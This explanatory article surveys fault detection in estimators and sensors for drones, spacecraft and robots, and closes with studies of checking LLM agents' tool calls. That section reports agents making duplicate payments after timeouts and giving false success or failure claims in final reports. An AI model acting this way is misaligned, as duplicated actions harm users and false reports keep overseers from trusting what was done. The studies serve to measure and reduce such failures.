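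The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The experiment gives some support for mixing models, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from independence.

### Watching the run of innovations

A simple gate ignores the evidence in a long run of disagreements. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends tracking a moving average for each sensor to use that evidence. The usual statistic is the squared innovation divided by the innovation's expected variance, S. When each reading is a single number, this statistic averages 1 if the filter's assumptions hold, and a lasting rise above 1 can reveal slow degradation.

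The table shows how long different alarms take to go off when a sensor delivers ten readings a second and its innovations shift by a fixed number of standard deviations. These times hold if the noise in successive innovations is independent and the filter does not absorb the shift.

| Size of the shift | Alarm after one innovation beyond 3 | Alarm after three in a row beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 37 seconds | 1,400 hours |
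| 1 | 4 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| 2 | 0.6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 0.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Requiring three in a row almost eliminates false alarms but makes small shifts very hard to detect. An alarm based on the average of 64 innovations, with a limit of 0.5, would detect a shift of 1 within 13 seconds and give a false alarm about once every 28 hours. Averaging works because it cancels most of the random error while preserving a steady shift.

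An alarm still doesn't show whether the sensor or the system's own estimate is wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) found that testing each innovation (the difference between a sensor reading and the filter's prediction) separately worked well for brief spikes but badly for intermittent dropouts, so it used a moving average for dropouts. When the average was too high, the filter ignored the sensor. On Hitomi, that response would have excluded the correct star-tracker readings.

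The pattern of disagreement across sensors can help identify the faulty one. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, a manual page for a widely used drone autopilot, explains that bad inertial data can produce large innovations (differences between predicted and measured values) for every other sensor, because the filter makes its predictions from the inertial data. If only one sensor disagrees, that sensor is more likely to be at fault. This rule has limits, because on HAKUTO-R the only sensor that disagreed with the inertial estimate was correct.

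Innovation tests also can't detect an error that the prediction and the reading share, such as a constant offset in a thermostat's only sensor.

The monitoring can even create its own loop. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) examines the effect of calculating the statistic only from readings that passed the gate. For a sensor that measures two quantities at once, the statistic should average 2, but after a gate that admits 95% of valid readings, it averages only 1.685 because the gate has removed the largest innovations.

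Software that adjusts the filter to bring this average back to 2 will set the assumed sensor noise too low. This narrows the gate, which then rejects more valid readings. In 1,200 simulated runs, the assumed noise variance ended at about 80% of its true value, and the filter used 91.0% of readings, compared with 93.6% without adjustment. The loop did little damage here, and correcting the target for the gate's effect largely removed the error. But a monitor meant to find a lockout should also count rejected readings, since they contain most of the evidence.

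### Resetting after repeated rejections

A limit on how long a filter can reject readings treats a long disagreement as evidence that the filter's estimate may be wrong. In ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter resets its position and velocity to the GPS values if the gate keeps rejecting GPS readings, usually for about seven seconds. Hitomi's software rejected correct star-tracker readings for almost six hours. A similar limit would probably have ended the rejections within seconds, and later readings could then have corrected the false bias.

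Resetting the filter is risky because the sensor it resets to may be faulty. The manual for PX4, another drone autopilot, describes two modes that respond in opposite ways when satellite data return during a flight.

| Mode | Satellite data wrong | Satellite data right, but estimate far off |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Resets to the wrong position | Resets to the right position |
| Dead reckoning | Rejects the data | Labels the correct data faulty |

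Neither mode is always safer. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* recommends the second for flights with intermittent loss of satellite signals, provided the drone has another source of position or velocity, such as a camera that tracks the ground. It describes the mode as experimental, with limited real-world testing. PX4 also can't detect false satellite data when the drone starts up, because it has no earlier estimate to compare the data with.

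*EKF3*, a user's report on ArduPilot's forum, describes a reset that seems to have gone wrong. A drone was flying steadily by camera when GPS returned with a position about 300 metres off, and the filter's position estimate jumped towards it. The user was feeding the camera's position into the filter as if it were GPS data, which may have contributed. A spoofer could exploit a reset rule like this by keeping up a false signal until the filter resets.

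A softer rule reduces the weight of a surprising reading without discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) increases the assumed noise of such a reading in proportion to how far its squared innovation exceeds the limit. In the earlier filter, with Q = 0.01, R = 1 and a limit of three standard deviations, a reading 5 units away would move the estimate by 0.48 with no gate, by 0 with a hard gate and by 0.20 with the softer rule. With the softer rule, a reading 50 units away would move it by only 0.02.

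The rule therefore protects well against wild readings, but it would give little weight to a real 3-kilometre jump like the one HAKUTO-R measured. *Uncertainty-Guided Live Measurement Sequencing for Fast SAR ADC Linearity Testing* (2025) does the opposite in a filter for testing electronic converters. After a surprising reading, the filter increases the uncertainty of its estimate, so the next few readings count for more. This helps if the estimate is wrong but does harm if the sensor has failed.

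### Different physics, and the effect instead of the command

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a storm makes a camera's measurements intermittently fail the gate while the radar works normally. The textbook advises relying on the healthier sensor but keeping the other running, so it can help detect faults and be used again later.

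PX4 can also run several filters on different combinations of sensors. With two inertial units and two magnetometers (electronic compasses), it runs four filters and chooses the one whose data are most consistent. This can isolate one bad magnetometer. But if a strong current disturbs both in the same way, the consistent data will be wrong, as when an Airbus rejected a working sensor because two frozen ones agreed.

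A sensor that measures the effect of an action removes another shared cause. The lamp at Three Mile Island depended on the command to the valve, so it left an operator's 10% suspicion of a stuck valve at 10%. Suppose a lamp connected to a position switch on the valve had been right 95% of the time. If it indicated "closed", Bayes' rule would reduce the suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.6%

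If the lamp indicated "open", the suspicion would rise to 68%. This calculation assumes that the switch's errors are unrelated to the valve's. If the same dirt jams both, the lamp becomes almost as uninformative as the original.

### Moving the system to expose a fault

Some faults can be detected only when the system moves. A small deliberate change in pitch would expose a frozen angle-of-attack sensor, because its reading would stay the same. Engineers call this active fault diagnosis. It resembles forced exploration in a learning system, but its aim is to tell specific faults apart rather than to find a better action.

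*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with one camera. The software considered three faults: a broken lens, an image changing too fast, and a scene with too little visible detail. For each possible turn, it predicted the results of six image tests under each fault. It chose a turn for which the predictions differed strongly between the faults, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. It then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each fault.

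Every method, including the passive ones, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the active method identified all three mild faults, and random turns worked less well than chosen ones. This supports moving deliberately when a fault is subtle, but the test covered only a few simulated cases, and the method assumes that just one fault from a prepared list is present at a time.

The predictions also start from the spacecraft's estimate of its own position and motion, so the diagnosis is not fully independent of that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the software may choose an uninformative turn or identify the wrong fault. Moving the spacecraft, like adding a watermark, can't reveal a steady offset.

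*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) reports that most earlier methods planned test inputs without considering the feedback controller. Its own method combines the search for a fault with the controller's normal task and safety limits. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) also designs test inputs for a system under feedback control, and these outperformed passive diagnosis in a simulation of a simple mechanical system. Neither paper shows how much extra movement from such tests an operator of a real machine would tolerate.

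### Staying where blindness is safe

Another approach is to plan for sensing failure. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, calculate the situations from which a vehicle could avoid a collision even if it never detected the other vehicle again. They first find every place the other vehicle could reach, then every starting position from which some manoeuvre avoids all those places. The vehicle stays within this safe set while its sensing works and carries out the manoeuvre if sensing fails.

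A simpler case shows how slow fault detection increases the distance a robot must keep from people. A robot moves at 1.2 metres per second towards a person who could approach at 1.5. It needs 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it travels 0.75 metres in the one second it takes to stop. The person could cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot must keep at least 2.25 metres away. If it takes another second to detect that its camera has failed, the minimum distance grows to 4.95 metres.

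This delay is the main weakness of the approach for self-confirming loops. Laine and colleagues assume that the vehicle immediately detects when it has lost sight of the other one. In a self-confirming loop, its system wrongly indicates that it can still see the other vehicle, so the safe set limits the damage only after a different check has raised an alarm. Their demonstration is also limited to a calculation for two idealised cars over five seconds, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

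### Falling back on something else

After an alarm, the vehicle needs a way to continue or stop that does not depend on the suspect estimate. PX4 keeps a backup estimate of the drone's heading, the direction it faces, without using the magnetometer. When the drone accelerates, its inertial sensors measure the direction of the acceleration relative to its body, while GPS shows how its velocity over the ground changes. If the drone accelerates forwards and GPS shows it gaining speed towards the east, it must be facing east. If navigation fails after take-off and the magnetometer seems to be at fault, PX4 resets the main filter's heading to the backup estimate.

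The backup works only after the drone has moved enough horizontally. It shares the GPS receiver and inertial sensors with the main filter, so it protects against a bad magnetometer but not against false satellite data.

ArduPilot uses a simpler fallback. If the filter's test values for at least two of compass, position and velocity exceed a threshold for one second, a drone in a GPS-dependent mode normally starts to land, and the pilot can still steer it. In one real case from the manual, interference, probably from a radio tower, made the GPS give wrong positions and speeds. The drone switched to landing soon after the test values for position and velocity both passed 0.8.

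A drone can land without a correct position estimate, but it still needs a correct estimate of which way is up, so landing would not solve an attitude error like Hitomi's. Hitomi's fallback, safe hold, used a separate sun sensor but failed because nobody had tested its thruster settings. Fallbacks rarely run in normal operation, so mistakes in them can stay hidden until an emergency.

### Checking what an agent has done

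A software agent can do the equivalent of measuring the valve by reading the database after changing it. This matters most when a reply goes missing. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the agent risks paying twice if it repeats the request and not paying at all if it doesn't. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that if both situations produce the same message, reasoning alone cannot guarantee the right choice.

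*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a remedy called verify-before-retry. After an unclear reply, the software checks whether the intended change is already present. It repeats the action only if the change is missing, and attaches an identifier that lets the receiving system ignore duplicates.

The agents all used a small Gemini model and were asked either to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or to record an invoice. The simulated tools sometimes timed out, returned old data or completed only part of a request. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had been sent. The table shows the share of 25 runs in which the agent repeated an action that should have happened once.

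| Fault level | Customer, immediate retry | Customer, check first | Invoice, immediate retry | Invoice, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The reductions at the highest fault level are too large to be due to chance. But the agents in the comparison had instructions to retry without checking, which a sensible agent might not do. The full method also combined the check with identifiers that block duplicates, so these figures don't measure the effect of the check alone.

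In a separate test at the medium level, agents that retried immediately completed about 58% of tasks, those that checked first and retried only if necessary completed 72%, and those that checked but never retried completed 80%. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that each retry creates another opportunity for a fault or duplicate. The difference between 72% and 80% may be noise, but the test suggests that checking accounts for most of the benefit.

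Wang tested whether a check also corrects what agents report at the end, using 144 matched pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same task, model and fault, and differed only in whether the agent could get authoritative evidence of the result. Some of the ordinary replies falsely indicated success, and others falsely indicated failure. The share of runs that ended in a wrong claim was 28 percentage points lower with the check (95% interval 18 to 38).

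The benefit varied widely between models. The share fell by 0.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it. It did not benefit because its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid the wrong claims the check was meant to prevent.

This caution may not extend to other tasks, since a user's wrong suggestion badly misled the same model in Xiao and Yu's search experiment. A cautious report also avoids a false claim but doesn't establish what happened. If an agent reports "I can't confirm the refund", somebody still has to find out whether the customer received the money.

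In a smaller test, the tools completed only part of a request but reported that they had finished. The check reduced wrong claims by 0.52 over 27 pairs. Wang created all these faults on purpose, so the results show how much a check helps when a fault occurs but don't measure how often faults occur in practice.

Some systems also check an agent's assumptions before it acts. *StateMirror* (2026) turns a coding agent's proposed action into statements such as "this file exists" and tests them against the real workspace. *ToolGate* (2026) sets conditions that must hold before and after each tool call. The conditions before the call accounted for 17.6% of its rejections, and nearly half of those were for invented details such as file names. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have failed.

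### When the check reads a bad record

Even an undamaged database can mislead an agent, because some systems take time to update all their copies of the data. An agent that reads an old copy may conclude that its payment failed and pay again. This could explain some of the duplicates that remained in the experiment by Mansoor and colleagues. Their software therefore allows a third answer, "unknown", and waits before checking again. Waiting solves slow updates, but it doesn't correct a damaged or falsified record.

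The check must also cover everything that should be true after the action. For example, an invoice may exist in the database with the wrong amount, and it would still pass a test for its existence. Somebody has to specify these conditions. If the agent does so itself, a misunderstanding of the task can lead it to take the wrong action and write a test that the action passes.

Writing the specification in two different formal languages helps a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) used language models to translate programming tasks into formal specifications. On one set of tasks, when two versions were both wrong, they had the same error in 25.2% of cases if they were in the same language and 21.9% if they were in different languages. On a second set, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. A model that misreads the task can still make the same mistake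 in both languages.

For a payment, a statement from the receiving bank would be a stronger check than a second query to the sender's database, because an attacker or software fault would have to corrupt both organisations' records in matching ways to go undetected. The statement would still not show whether the agent had paid the right person.

### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Even an independent check can be unhelpful if faults are rare, because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose it catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of correct actions. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If one in five is faulty, 83% are. The same check could therefore be useful for an unreliable agent but frustrate an airliner's pilots with false alarms.

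The right alarm threshold also depends on how much is lost by stopping needlessly (S) and by carrying on with a real fault (M). Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds S/(S + M). If a warehouse loses one minute of work to a needless stop and the equivalent of 999 minutes to a collision, the robot should stop when that probability exceeds 0.1%.

Stopping has much worse consequences for some machines. According to ArduPilot's documentation, a low threshold may make a drone land during an aggressive manoeuvre, while a high one lets a drone with a false position fly further away. In ground vehicles, according to their version of the documentation, a low threshold may cause needless stops in hard turns or on rough ground. A lunar lander close to the surface can't stop and wait, so its designers need a second way to estimate altitude more than they need another alarm.

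### Measures in service and measures on paper

The methods in everyday use are not the ones with the best published measurements.

| Measure | Where people have tried it | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after repeated rejections | Drones in service | A description of the rule, without success rates |
| Landing when the estimate is suspect | Drones in service | One logged incident |
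| Dead-reckoning mode | Drones, as an experimental feature | Limited real-world testing |
| Active fault diagnosis | Simulation | Three camera faults, mild and severe |
| Staying where blindness is safe | Calculation | Two idealised cars |
| Verify-before-retry | Simulated software | Two tasks, 300 runs in the main comparison |
| Checking before a final report | Simulated software | 144 matched pairs, three models |

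A complete system would combine several of these methods. Or's review of robots and vehicles run by learned models proposes a final check before every physical action. The check could approve, change or block the action, switch to a fallback, or ask a person. One version approves an action only if it would be safe in every state that the evidence allows. This works only if those states include the true one, which an overconfident estimator may rule out.

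According to Or, no single line of research yet provides the whole check. Or runs a company in this field and so has an interest in there being a gap, but the table supports the same conclusion.

Drone operators could fill part of the gap with data they already have. ArduPilot's flight logs record innovations, so researchers could look for resets and compare the position before and after each one with video or a survey-grade receiver. That would show how often a reset corrected a wrong estimate and how often it replaced a good estimate with a bad one.
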